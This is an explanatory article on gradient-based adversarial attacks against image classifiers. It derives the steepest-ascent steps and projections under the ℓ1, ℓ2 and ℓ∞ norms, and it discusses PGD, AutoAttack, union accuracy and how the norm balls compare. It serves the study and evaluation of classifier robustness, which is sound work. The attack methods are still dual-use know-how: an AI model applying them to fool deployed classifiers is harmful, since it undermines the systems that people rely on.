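# Steepest gradient ascent under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and why adversarial attacks mix them

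## Adversarial perturbations and three ways to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. The inputs are usually images, and the change can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record, which changed the answer given by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network.

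Most researchers measure how small a perturbation is with the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker may make and which direction is steepest when the attacker follows the gradient of the loss. Some attacks combine norms because no single norm covers the changes that the other two allow.

### The classifier and the gradient of its loss

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly those scores fit the correct class y. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of y. This loss is near zero when the probability of y is near one, and it grows as that probability falls toward zero.

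Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights, and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓL(x, y). This is a list of d numbers, one for each input value, and the i-th number is the rate at which the loss rises as xᵢ increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind weight gradients, yields the input gradient cheaply too. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is then roughly linear:

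L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d

Computing g requires access to the model's internals, so an attack that uses g is called "white-box". A "black-box" attack uses only the model's outputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why tiny input changes can matter. If an attacker raises each input value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, the output rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, while the largest single change stays at ε. With 3072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the output rises by about 96 times the average absolute weight. They hypothesized that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

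### The norms and the sets they define

For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, …, δ_d:

- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²);
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

The perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, an ℓ2 norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4. If the third entry increases from 0 to 0.4, the ℓ1 norm rises to 1.1 and the ℓ2 norm to about 0.64, but the ℓ∞ norm stays at 0.4. An attacker under an ℓ∞ limit can therefore change every entry by up to that limit, whereas under an ℓ1 limit each change uses up part of the total allowed.

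A threat model is the set of perturbations that an attacker may use. It is usually a norm ball, the set of all perturbations δ whose norm is at most some radius ε. Images also have a box constraint, which requires every value of x + δ to stay in its valid range, here [0,1]. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, include this range in the definition of the threat model, so the attacker searches the intersection of the ball and the box. Croce and Hein (2021) point out in *Mind the Box* that the box restricts the ℓ1 ball most, because the usual ℓ1 radius is many times the range of a single value.

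The ball stands in for the changes that should not alter the correct answer, which are harder to define. For ℓ∞, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a fairly concrete argument: an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every single change is smaller than that. The radii in common use are larger than 1/255, so choosing them depends on a judgement about what looks similar to people. That judgement can be wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) mention an earlier report of 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7. No classifier could truly reach that accuracy, because an attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

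The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, of which 10,000 serve for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3072. The usual radii are

- ε = 12 for ℓ1,
- ε = 0.5 for ℓ2,
- ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞.

The ℓ1 budget allows an attacker to turn four black pixels white if nothing else changes. The ℓ2 budget allows a change to one colour value of half its range. The ℓ∞ budget allows changes to all 3072 values, each by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps.

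*RAMP* (2024), a paper on training classifiers to withstand several norms at once, calls these three "the standard values", and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the same ones in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They are still only conventions, and a robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm and radius. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, both papers use 4/255 for ℓ∞, but *RAMP* uses 255 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2, while Scionis and colleagues use 40 and 3.

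### Searching the ball: projected gradient descent

With the threat model in place, the attack is an optimisation problem. Find the perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0,1]^d

For a neural network this problem has no closed-form solution, and the loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball. The workhorse method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It climbs the loss despite its name, which comes from the equivalent problem of descending the negative loss. The loop runs as follows:

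1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Take a step of fixed size in the direction that raises the linearised loss most.
4. If the step has left the allowed set, project: replace the point with the closest allowed point, in Euclidean distance.
5. Repeat from the second step until the iterations run out.

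Projection onto an ℓ∞ ball clips each entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. Projection onto an ℓ2 ball scales δ down to length ε if it is longer than that. Projection onto an ℓ1 ball is harder to compute than either.

This loop uses a norm twice, once to choose the step and once in the projection. The procedure doesn't require the two norms to match, but Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) note in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that attackers typically use the same one for both.

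### From one sign step to many

PGD grew out of a much cruder attack, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. It takes a single step, computing g once and then adding ε to every value where g is positive and subtracting ε where g is negative. This step increases a linearised loss as much as an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger neural network to 89.4%.

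Because the attack took so little computation, it was also practical to train on its output. In this method, called adversarial training, the network learns to correctly classify perturbed inputs that are continually regenerated against its current version. For the stronger network's design, the error rate on sign-step examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This result is limited because the same one-step attack generated the adversarial examples for both training and testing.

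Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the sign step many times with smaller steps, clipping after each one, and called the result the Basic Iterative Method. Mądry and colleagues recognised this as PGD on the ℓ∞ ball and built a general account around it. In their formulation, adversarial training is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

minimise over the weights θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

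The inner problem is the attack and the outer one is the defence. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed perturbation of that input fools the network. In practice, nobody computes the inner maximum exactly, but Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD gets close enough. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. They ran these restarts inside ℓ∞ balls, so the finding is about ℓ∞ perturbations.

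Their experiments also showed that a single step misses many adversarial examples that PGD finds. At larger radii, networks trained only on sign-step examples overfitted to them and had no real resistance to PGD. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the single sign step and to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

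They said they worked with ℓ∞ because others had recently studied the ℓ∞ ball as a natural notion of a small change, and because sign steps made the step size easier to choose, since every value moves by the same amount. They added that fuller notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for later research, but most of the field still used ℓ∞. Of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein collected from recent defence papers for their 2020 evaluation, 43 were trained for ℓ∞ robustness, 6 for ℓ2 and none for ℓ1.

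### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack, for a given norm and radius. Researchers can measure an upper bound on the true value, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists, but a failed attack may have missed one.

Bad searches are common. Croce and Hein traced many of them to two features of ordinary PGD: the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which users have to pick by hand, and the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the computed gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead gradient attacks even though adversarial inputs exist nearby.

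Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that the user does not have to tune:

- a version of PGD called APGD, with cross-entropy loss, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, returning to the best point so far;
- APGD again, with a loss that ignores any rescaling of the scores, aimed in turn at nine different wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball;
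- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The attacks use the same norm and radius but search in different ways. One CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, which Croce and Hein tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, shows why this variety helps. APGD with cross-entropy left the model with 79.67% robust accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on clean images. FAB reduced it to 40.73%, and the full ensemble to 40.22%. Combining attacks also helps when none of them fails badly, because different attacks succeed on different images. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack reduced robust accuracy to 44.28% and the ensemble to 44.04%, compared with 47.04% in the original evaluation. For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the defence papers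 had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points.

The 2020 evaluation covered ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and Croce and Hein added an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack in 2021. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack's scores to rank models under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but not ℓ1. It held more than 120 defence models according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

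AutoAttack is a good benchmark, but the robust accuracy it measures is not the true minimum. Scionis and colleagues assembled larger ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest successful perturbation. On 13 held-out models, their largest ensemble lowered ℓ2 robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did at the standard radii. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger. They also object to testing at a single radius. When they varied the ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

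Running AutoAttack once per norm gives three robust accuracies, which do not show how a model fares against an attacker who can use whichever norm works. Researchers measure that with union accuracy, the share of inputs that withstand attacks under every norm considered, each at its own radius. The name refers to the union of the three norm balls, from which the attacker may choose any perturbation. Maini and colleagues count an image as not robust if any attack under any norm succeeds.

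Suppose that, of ten test images, the ℓ∞ attack breaks images 1, 2 and 3, the ℓ2 attack breaks 3 and 4, and the ℓ1 attack breaks 4, 5 and 6. The separate robust accuracies are 70%, 80% and 70%, but only four images survive all three attacks, so the union accuracy is 40%. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, and weak attacks can make it too high. If the ℓ1 attack had missed images 5 and 6, the same model would have scored 60%.

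## The steepest ascent step under each norm

Each PGD iteration needs a step direction. The best direction depends on both the gradient and the norm, which determines how much of the attacker's budget each change uses.

Let g be the gradient at the current point, v the step and α its maximum length. If the loss were exactly linear, the step would raise it by g·v = g₁v₁ + … + g_d v_d. The steepest ascent step solves

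maximise g·v over all v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ α

where p is 1, 2 or ∞. Without the limit on length the problem would have no solution, because doubling v doubles the gain. Maini and colleagues write the step in this form, though they call it "steepest descent", the usual name in work on minimisation. The idea is much older than adversarial attacks. A lecture note from the University of Waterloo credits it to Kantorovich, who in 1945 defined the steepest direction for a general norm.

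### The best gain is a dual norm

Hölder's inequality limits what any step can gain. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

g·v ≤ ‖v‖ₚ · ‖g‖_q

p = ∞ pairs with q = 1, p = 1 pairs with q = ∞, and p = 2 pairs with q = 2. A step of length at most α therefore gains at most α‖g‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is called the dual norm of ‖·‖ₚ. Some step always reaches this limit, and a short proof for each norm shows which one.

**ℓ∞.** No entry of v exceeds α in size, so

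g·v ≤ |g₁||v₁| + … + |g_d||v_d| ≤ α(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = α‖g‖₁

The first inequality becomes an equality when each vᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ, and the second when |vᵢ| = α wherever gᵢ is not zero. The step v = α·sign(g) satisfies both conditions. With α = ε, this is the fast gradient sign method. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives sign descent, a method for training network weights, in the same way.

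**ℓ1.** Let j be the coordinate where |gⱼ| is largest. Then

g·v ≤ |gⱼ|(|v₁| + … + |v_d|) ≤ α|gⱼ| = α‖g‖∞

Under the ℓ1 norm, the steepest ascent step changes only the coordinate j where the gradient is largest in absolute value. It uses the full ℓ1 budget α there, changing that coordinate by α·sign(gⱼ).

**ℓ2.** A squared length is never negative, so

0 ≤ ‖v/α − g/‖g‖₂‖₂² = ‖v‖₂²/α² + 1 − 2g·v/(α‖g‖₂) ≤ 2 − 2g·v/(α‖g‖₂)

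Rearranging gives g·v ≤ α‖g‖₂. Equality requires the two vectors in the first expression to coincide, which means v = αg/‖g‖₂.

The ℓ2 solution is unique whenever g is not zero, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ solutions may not be. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) gives the full set of optimal steps. Under ℓ∞, any entry of the step where the gradient is zero can take any value from −α to α. Under ℓ1, if several coordinates tie for the largest gradient magnitude, the attacker can split the budget among them in any proportion.

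*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui et al., 2022) lists the same three closed forms for a gradient z, but its appendix gives the constraint as ‖v − z‖ₚ = ε instead of the intended ‖v‖ₚ = ε.

The three steps belong to one family. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the optimal vᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and a size proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the step is proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the exponent falls toward 0 and the changes become equal in size. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ| dominates the step.

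### A gradient with four coordinates

For g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0), the ℓ1 norm is 4.5, the ℓ2 norm is √10.25 ≈ 3.20, and the ℓ∞ norm is 3.

| Norm limiting the step | Steepest ascent step | Gain in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | α(1, −1, 1, 0) | 4.5α |
| ℓ2 | α(0.94, −0.31, 0.16, 0) | about 3.20α |
| ℓ1 | α(1, 0, 0, 0) | 3α |

The sign step has the largest gain because the same α allows a larger set of steps under ℓ∞, which doesn't make ℓ∞ the strongest norm for an attack. Any step with an ℓ1 norm of at most α also has an ℓ2 norm of at most α, and any step with an ℓ2 norm of at most α also has an ℓ∞ norm of at most α. The best gain under ℓ∞ is therefore always at least as large as under ℓ2, which is at least as large as under ℓ1. The sign step in the table has an ℓ1 norm of 3α. Scaled down to an ℓ1 norm of α, it would gain 1.5α, half as much as the ℓ1 step.

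In practice each norm has its own step size. For CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used 0.003 for ℓ∞, 0.05 for ℓ2 and 1.0 for ℓ1. With those values, which step gains the most depends on how the gradient is spread over the 3072 inputs. If every entry has magnitude 1, the closed-form ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps gain about 9.2, 2.8 and 1. If a single entry has magnitude 1 and the rest are zero, they gain 0.003, 0.05 and 1.

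### What each step leaves out

The sign step discards the gradient's magnitudes. In the example, the third coordinate moves as far as the first, although its gradient is one sixth as large. A coordinate with a gradient of 0.000001 would also move by the full α, and the direction of that move could depend on rounding error. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this has no disadvantage for the attacker, because moving one coordinate doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

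The ℓ1 step uses only the position and sign of the gradient entry with the largest absolute value. If the two largest entries were 3 and 2.99, the step would change only the input value corresponding to the first, and a slight change in the gradient could switch the whole step to the other. Changing one coordinate per step is also slow on an image with thousands of values, so practical ℓ1 attacks usually change several at once.

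The ℓ2 step keeps the proportions between the gradient's coordinates, so the first coordinate moves three times as far as the second and six times as far as the third.

None of the three steps depends on the gradient's length, so multiplying g by ten leaves them unchanged. Discarding the length is useful in practice, according to Maini and colleagues, because gradients at unperturbed inputs are typically too small for plain gradient steps to make efficient progress. Work on optimisation often keeps the length. *Sign-SGD via Parameter-Free Optimization* (2025), for example, describes a version of the sign step multiplied by ‖g‖₁, so the step shrinks as the gradient does.

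*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) points out that the scaled sign step converges on smooth functions with a constant step size, while the plain sign step does not. An attack with fixed-length steps can therefore keep jumping back and forth across a peak inside the ball. One way to avoid this is to halve the step when progress stalls, as APGD does.

### Returning to the ball

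When a step leaves the ball, projection uses Euclidean distance whichever norm defines the ball, so the three projections do not follow the same pattern as the three steps. Take δ = (0.9, −0.6, 0.2, 0), which has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.9, an ℓ2 norm of 1.1 and an ℓ1 norm of 1.7.

For an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.5, clipping gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0). The third entry doesn't change because it was already within the limit.

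For an ℓ2 ball with ε = 0.55, rescaling by ε/‖δ‖₂ halves every entry and gives (0.45, −0.3, 0.1, 0).

For an ℓ1 ball, projection subtracts the same amount η from the size of every entry and sets an entry to zero if it is smaller than η. This operation is called soft-thresholding. The remaining work is to find the η that brings the total down to exactly ε, and sorting makes that easy:

1. Sort the absolute values from largest to smallest: γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … ≥ γ_d.
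2. Find the largest j for which γⱼ − (γ₁ + … + γⱼ − ε)/j is positive, and call it ρ. This is the number of entries that stay nonzero.
3. Set η = (γ₁ + … + γ_ρ − ε)/ρ.
4. Replace each δᵢ with sign(δᵢ)·max(|δᵢ| − η, 0).

With ε = 1, the sorted values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The test in step 2 gives

- 0.9 − (0.9 − 1)/1 = 1.0 for j = 1,
- 0.6 − (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.35 for j = 2,
- 0.2 − (1.7 − 1)/3 ≈ −0.03 for j = 3,
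- 0 − (1.7 − 1)/4 = −0.175 for j = 4.

So ρ = 2 and η = (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. The projected perturbation is (0.65, −0.35, 0, 0), which has an ℓ1 norm of 1 and lies about 0.41 from δ. Dividing δ by 1.7 also gives a point with an ℓ1 norm of 1, but that point lies about 0.45 from δ, so it is not the projection.

The ℓ1 projection can therefore set small changes to zero, which ℓ2 rescaling never does. Sorting takes most of the computing time, which grows in proportion to d log d, as Croce and Hein note. The last line of the algorithm in Maini and colleagues, and in the restatement by Tran and colleagues, has the sorted value γᵢ where the formula needs the unsorted |δᵢ|. Using γᵢ would pair sizes with the wrong coordinates.

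These formulas account only for the norm-ball constraint. Attacks on images must also keep x + δ within [0,1], commonly by clipping it after the projection.

### The norm of the step and the norm of the limit

The norm that determines the step can differ from the norm that bounds the perturbation. For example, an attacker can take ℓ2 steps and still produce a valid ℓ∞ attack, as long as they project the perturbation onto the ℓ∞ ball.

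There is a simple argument for measuring the step and the limit in the same norm. If the loss is exactly linear and the attack starts at the original image, a single step of length ε in that norm reaches the best point in the ball, and the projection changes nothing. If the norms differ, the attack may need many more steps. For g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0) and an ℓ∞ limit, the best perturbation moves the first three coordinates to the edge. Small sign steps bring all three there at the same time. With Euclidean steps and clipping, the third coordinate takes six times as long to get there as the first, because its gradient is one sixth as large.

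Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of mismatch in *Rethinking PGD Attack*. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, tuning the step size separately for each method. One attack used sign steps, and another used the raw gradient, which points in the same direction as the ℓ2 step but varies in length. They also proposed a third attack, which adds up raw gradients and clips only the copy of the running total that it feeds to the network.

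| Update | Robust accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Entries at the edge after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, clipped | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient, unclipped total | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Clipped raw gradients were ahead at first but fell behind from the fourth step on, when many entries were still far from the edge. The early lead is hard to interpret because the sign attack started from a random point, while the other two started from the original image.

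Yang and colleagues attribute the later result to the larger changes that sign steps make, and support this with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gain from a step, so larger changes could produce larger gains but need not. The third attack also complicates the explanation, since it beat sign steps despite having fewer entries at the edge.

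Sign steps were stronger than clipped raw gradients in 15 of 19 combinations of model and radius, by up to 4.9 percentage points. The attack with the unclipped total was stronger than sign steps in 17 combinations, by at most 1.15 points, and tied in the other two. Matching the step to the limit is therefore a sensible default, but a strong attack doesn't require it, and how the attack stores its progress can matter as much as whether it takes the sign.

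### When the loss curves

The derivation so far treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only for short steps. Balles and colleagues measure the departure from linearity with a smoothness constant L. It limits how fast the gradient can change: over a move of length r, the gradient changes by at most Lr in the dual norm. They work with descent, but turned around for ascent their bound guarantees that a steepest step of length α gains at least

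α‖g‖∗ − Lα²/2

where ‖g‖∗ is the dual norm of the gradient. The guarantee is largest at α = ‖g‖∗/L, where it equals ‖g‖∗²/(2L). At twice that length it has fallen to zero, and a longer step may lower the loss. Many networks have gradients that jump at certain points, so for them the bound is only a guide.

Each norm has its own L, and a norm with a larger linear gain can also have a larger penalty for curvature. Consider two input values and two possible losses, each with gradient (1, 1) at the starting point:

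- in the coupled loss, the change is v₁ + v₂ − ½(v₁ + v₂)²;
- in the separate loss, the change is v₁ + v₂ − ½(v₁² + v₂²).

With α = 1, the steps are (1, 1) for ℓ∞, about (0.71, 0.71) for ℓ2, and (1, 0) for ℓ1 if the attacker breaks the tie in favour of the first value.

| Step | Linear prediction | Actual gain, coupled loss | Actual gain, separate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
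| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the coupled loss, raising one value reduces the benefit of raising the other. The sign step raises both by the full amount and does not increase the loss, so the linear ranking is exactly reversed. In the separate loss, the linear ranking still holds.

Balles and colleagues turn this into general conditions. They compare the guaranteed improvements, ‖g‖₁²/L∞ for sign steps and ‖g‖₂²/L₂ for Euclidean ones, leaving out a shared factor of one half. The constant L∞ is never smaller than L₂ and can be up to d times as large. For the four-coordinate gradient, ‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂² is 20.25/10.25 ≈ 1.98, so the sign step has the better guarantee only if L∞ is less than about 1.98 times L₂. Sign steps are favoured by

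- a gradient spread evenly over many coordinates,
- curvature that acts mostly on each coordinate separately, as in the separate loss above,
- a few directions with far stronger curvature than the average.

Balles and colleagues checked the two curvature conditions on synthetic quadratic functions, running each method for 100 iterations. Sign steps did better when one direction was much more curved than the others and lay roughly along a coordinate axis. Euclidean steps did much better when the curvature was more even and the axes were strongly rotated.

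They also cite measurements that found both properties in neural networks, but these were for the loss as a function of the weights. An attack increases the loss by changing the input, and the curvature with respect to the input may be quite different. So the result explains why sign steps can be good optimisers, but it doesn't establish that they are better for attacks.

The closest results for single-coordinate steps are in *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection* (Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015). The Gauss-Southwell rule always updates the coordinate with the largest gradient, which is steepest descent under the ℓ1 norm. An earlier analysis had given the rule a convergence rate no better than that of picking coordinates at random. Nutini and colleagues measured curvature in the ℓ1 norm instead and proved a rate that can be up to n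 times faster, where n is the number of variables.

The advantage depends on the function. On a quadratic whose coordinates do not interact, the rule has no advantage if all coordinates are equally curved, but its advantage approaches the full factor of n if one coordinate is much flatter than the others. These results assume a convex function and no norm-ball constraint, and neither assumption fits an attack on a neural network.

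The argument for coordinate steps over full gradient steps is that they take less computation. Nutini and colleagues recommend them for problems where n single-coordinate updates take about as much computation as one full gradient step. An attacker using backpropagation saves no computation this way, because one pass computes all the input derivatives, and the attacker must run that pass even if the step changes only one value.

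## How the three sets of allowed changes differ

In two dimensions, the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. In three dimensions, they become an octahedron, a solid sphere and a cube. The 3072-dimensional versions for CIFAR-10 keep these names, except that mathematicians call the octahedron a cross-polytope.

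### Extreme points and what they do to an image

An extreme point of a ball is a point that does not lie between two other points of the ball. A linear loss always reaches its maximum over the ball at an extreme point, so an attacker facing such a loss would choose one as the perturbation.

- The cross-polytope has 2d = 6144 extreme points. Each one spends the whole budget on a single value, either up or down.
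- The cube has 2^3072 corners, roughly 10^925, one for every possible pattern of signs.
- On the sphere, every surface point is extreme.

A corner of the ℓ∞ ball changes each of the 3072 values by eight brightness steps, which looks like faint noise over the whole picture. The box rules out the extreme points of the ℓ1 ball, so the attacker pushes a few values to 0 or 1. If every value starts at 0.5, the budget is enough to change 24 of them this way. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein calculated that the average number is slightly higher for random starting values. More than 99% of the values stay the same, so the change looks like a few specks.

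The extreme points of the ℓ2 ball include a change of 0.5 to a single value and a change of 0.009, or about 2.3 brightness steps, to each of the 3072 values. Most extreme points change some values a lot and the rest a little.

### No ball contains another

At the standard radii of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, each norm allows some perturbations that the other two do not.

| Perturbation | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | Allowed under |
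|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 values move by 1 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | ℓ1 only |
| One value moves by 0.1, the other 3071 by 0.005 | 15.5 | 0.29 | 0.1 | ℓ2 only |
| All 3072 values move by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | ℓ∞ only |

Croce and Hein (2019) give the general condition in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. For p < q, neither ball contains the other when

ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q

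If ε_p were below the lower limit, the ℓp ball would fit inside the ℓq ball. Above the upper limit, even the point of the ℓq ball with the largest ℓp norm would lie inside the ℓp ball. With d = 3072, the three pairs give

- 0.5 < 12 < 27.7 for ℓ1 and ℓ2,
- 0.031 < 0.5 < 1.74 for ℓ2 and ℓ∞,
- 0.031 < 12 < 96.4 for ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

The upper limits are the norms of the most spread-out perturbations. For example, the ℓ2 ball contains points with an ℓ1 norm of up to 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 27.7, so an ℓ1 radius of 28 would have made the ℓ2 attack redundant. These limits grow with the number of input values, so radii that work for small images may not suit large ones.

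The balls also differ in volume, but volume is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. *RAMP* uses volume to pick ℓ∞ and ℓ1 as the two norms that matter most at the standard radii, but the usual volume formulas rank ℓ1 last. A cube with the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball has sides of 0.063, compared with 0.037 for the ℓ2 ball and 0.021 for the ℓ1 ball. In 3072 dimensions, these differences in side length become enormous differences in volume. The choice of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 is still reasonable, but because of gains rather than volume.

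Croce and Hein also checked how often perturbations found by an attack under one norm lie inside the ball of another. They ran PGD on normally trained networks for four image datasets, using smaller radii than the standard ones (on CIFAR-10, 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞). No ℓ1 perturbation lay inside the ℓ∞ ball, and no ℓ∞ perturbation lay inside the ℓ1 ball. Of the ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, 16% lay inside the ℓ∞ ball and none inside the ℓ1 ball. PGD tends to push perturbations to the edge of its own ball, so little overlap is to be expected. The attacks make different changes, but they could still succeed on the same images.

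### Which norm gains the most from a linear loss

If the loss is linear, the best perturbation under each norm raises it by the radius times the dual norm of the gradient, ε₁‖g‖∞, ε₂‖g‖₂ or ε∞‖g‖₁. Suppose the gradient has k entries of magnitude 1 and zeros everywhere else. Its ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms are then 1, √k and k, so the gains at the standard radii are

- 12 under ℓ1,
- 0.5√k under ℓ2,
- (8/255)k under ℓ∞.

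The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ gains are equal at k = 12 × 255/8 = 382.5, so the ℓ1 gain is larger when up to 382 values matter, and the ℓ∞ gain is larger from 383 on.

The ℓ1 figure does not account for the box constraint. If each of the k values starts at 0.5, it can change by only 0.5, so the ℓ1 gain is k/2 until it reaches the full 12 at k = 24. If each value could move across the whole range, the gain would reach 12 at k = 12. Values already at the limit in the direction of the gradient add nothing under any norm.

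| k | ℓ1, no box | ℓ1, values start at 0.5 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 12 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 383 | 12 | 12 | 9.8 | 12.02 |
| 1000 | 12 | 12 | 15.8 | 31.4 |
| 3072 | 12 | 12 | 27.7 | 96.4 |

The ℓ2 gain is never strictly the largest of the three. It ties with the ℓ1 gain for largest at k = 1, when the box limits the ℓ1 gain, and it is the smallest between k = 254 and k = 576.

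Real gradients have entries of many different sizes, but without the box the same thing happens. No entry is larger than ‖g‖∞, so

‖g‖₂² = |g₁|² + … + |g_d|² ≤ ‖g‖∞ · ‖g‖₁

The larger of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. The better of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ gains is therefore at least

√(ε₁‖g‖∞ · ε∞‖g‖₁) ≥ √(ε₁ε∞) · ‖g‖₂

At the standard radii, √(ε₁ε∞) is about 0.61, so for any gradient, either the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ attack beats an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 by at least 22%. The ℓ1 attack is the stronger of the two when the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖∞, which plays the role of k, is below 382.5, and the ℓ∞ attack is stronger when it is above.

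### The convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls

Croce and Hein (2019) explain this result geometrically, using the convex hull of the two balls, which is the smallest convex set that contains both. The hull consists of every weighted average of a point in one ball and a point in the other, and many of these averages lie in neither ball.

For an input with two values, let ε₁ = 1.5 and ε∞ = 1. The ℓ1 ball has a corner at (1.5, 0) and the ℓ∞ ball has one at (1, 1). Their midpoint, (1.25, 0.5), has an ℓ1 norm of 1.75 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1.25, so it lies outside both balls but inside the hull. The largest disc inside the union of the two balls has radius √1.25 ≈ 1.12, because (1, 0.5) is one of the points on the union's edge nearest the origin. The largest disc inside the hull has radius 3/√5 ≈ 1.34.

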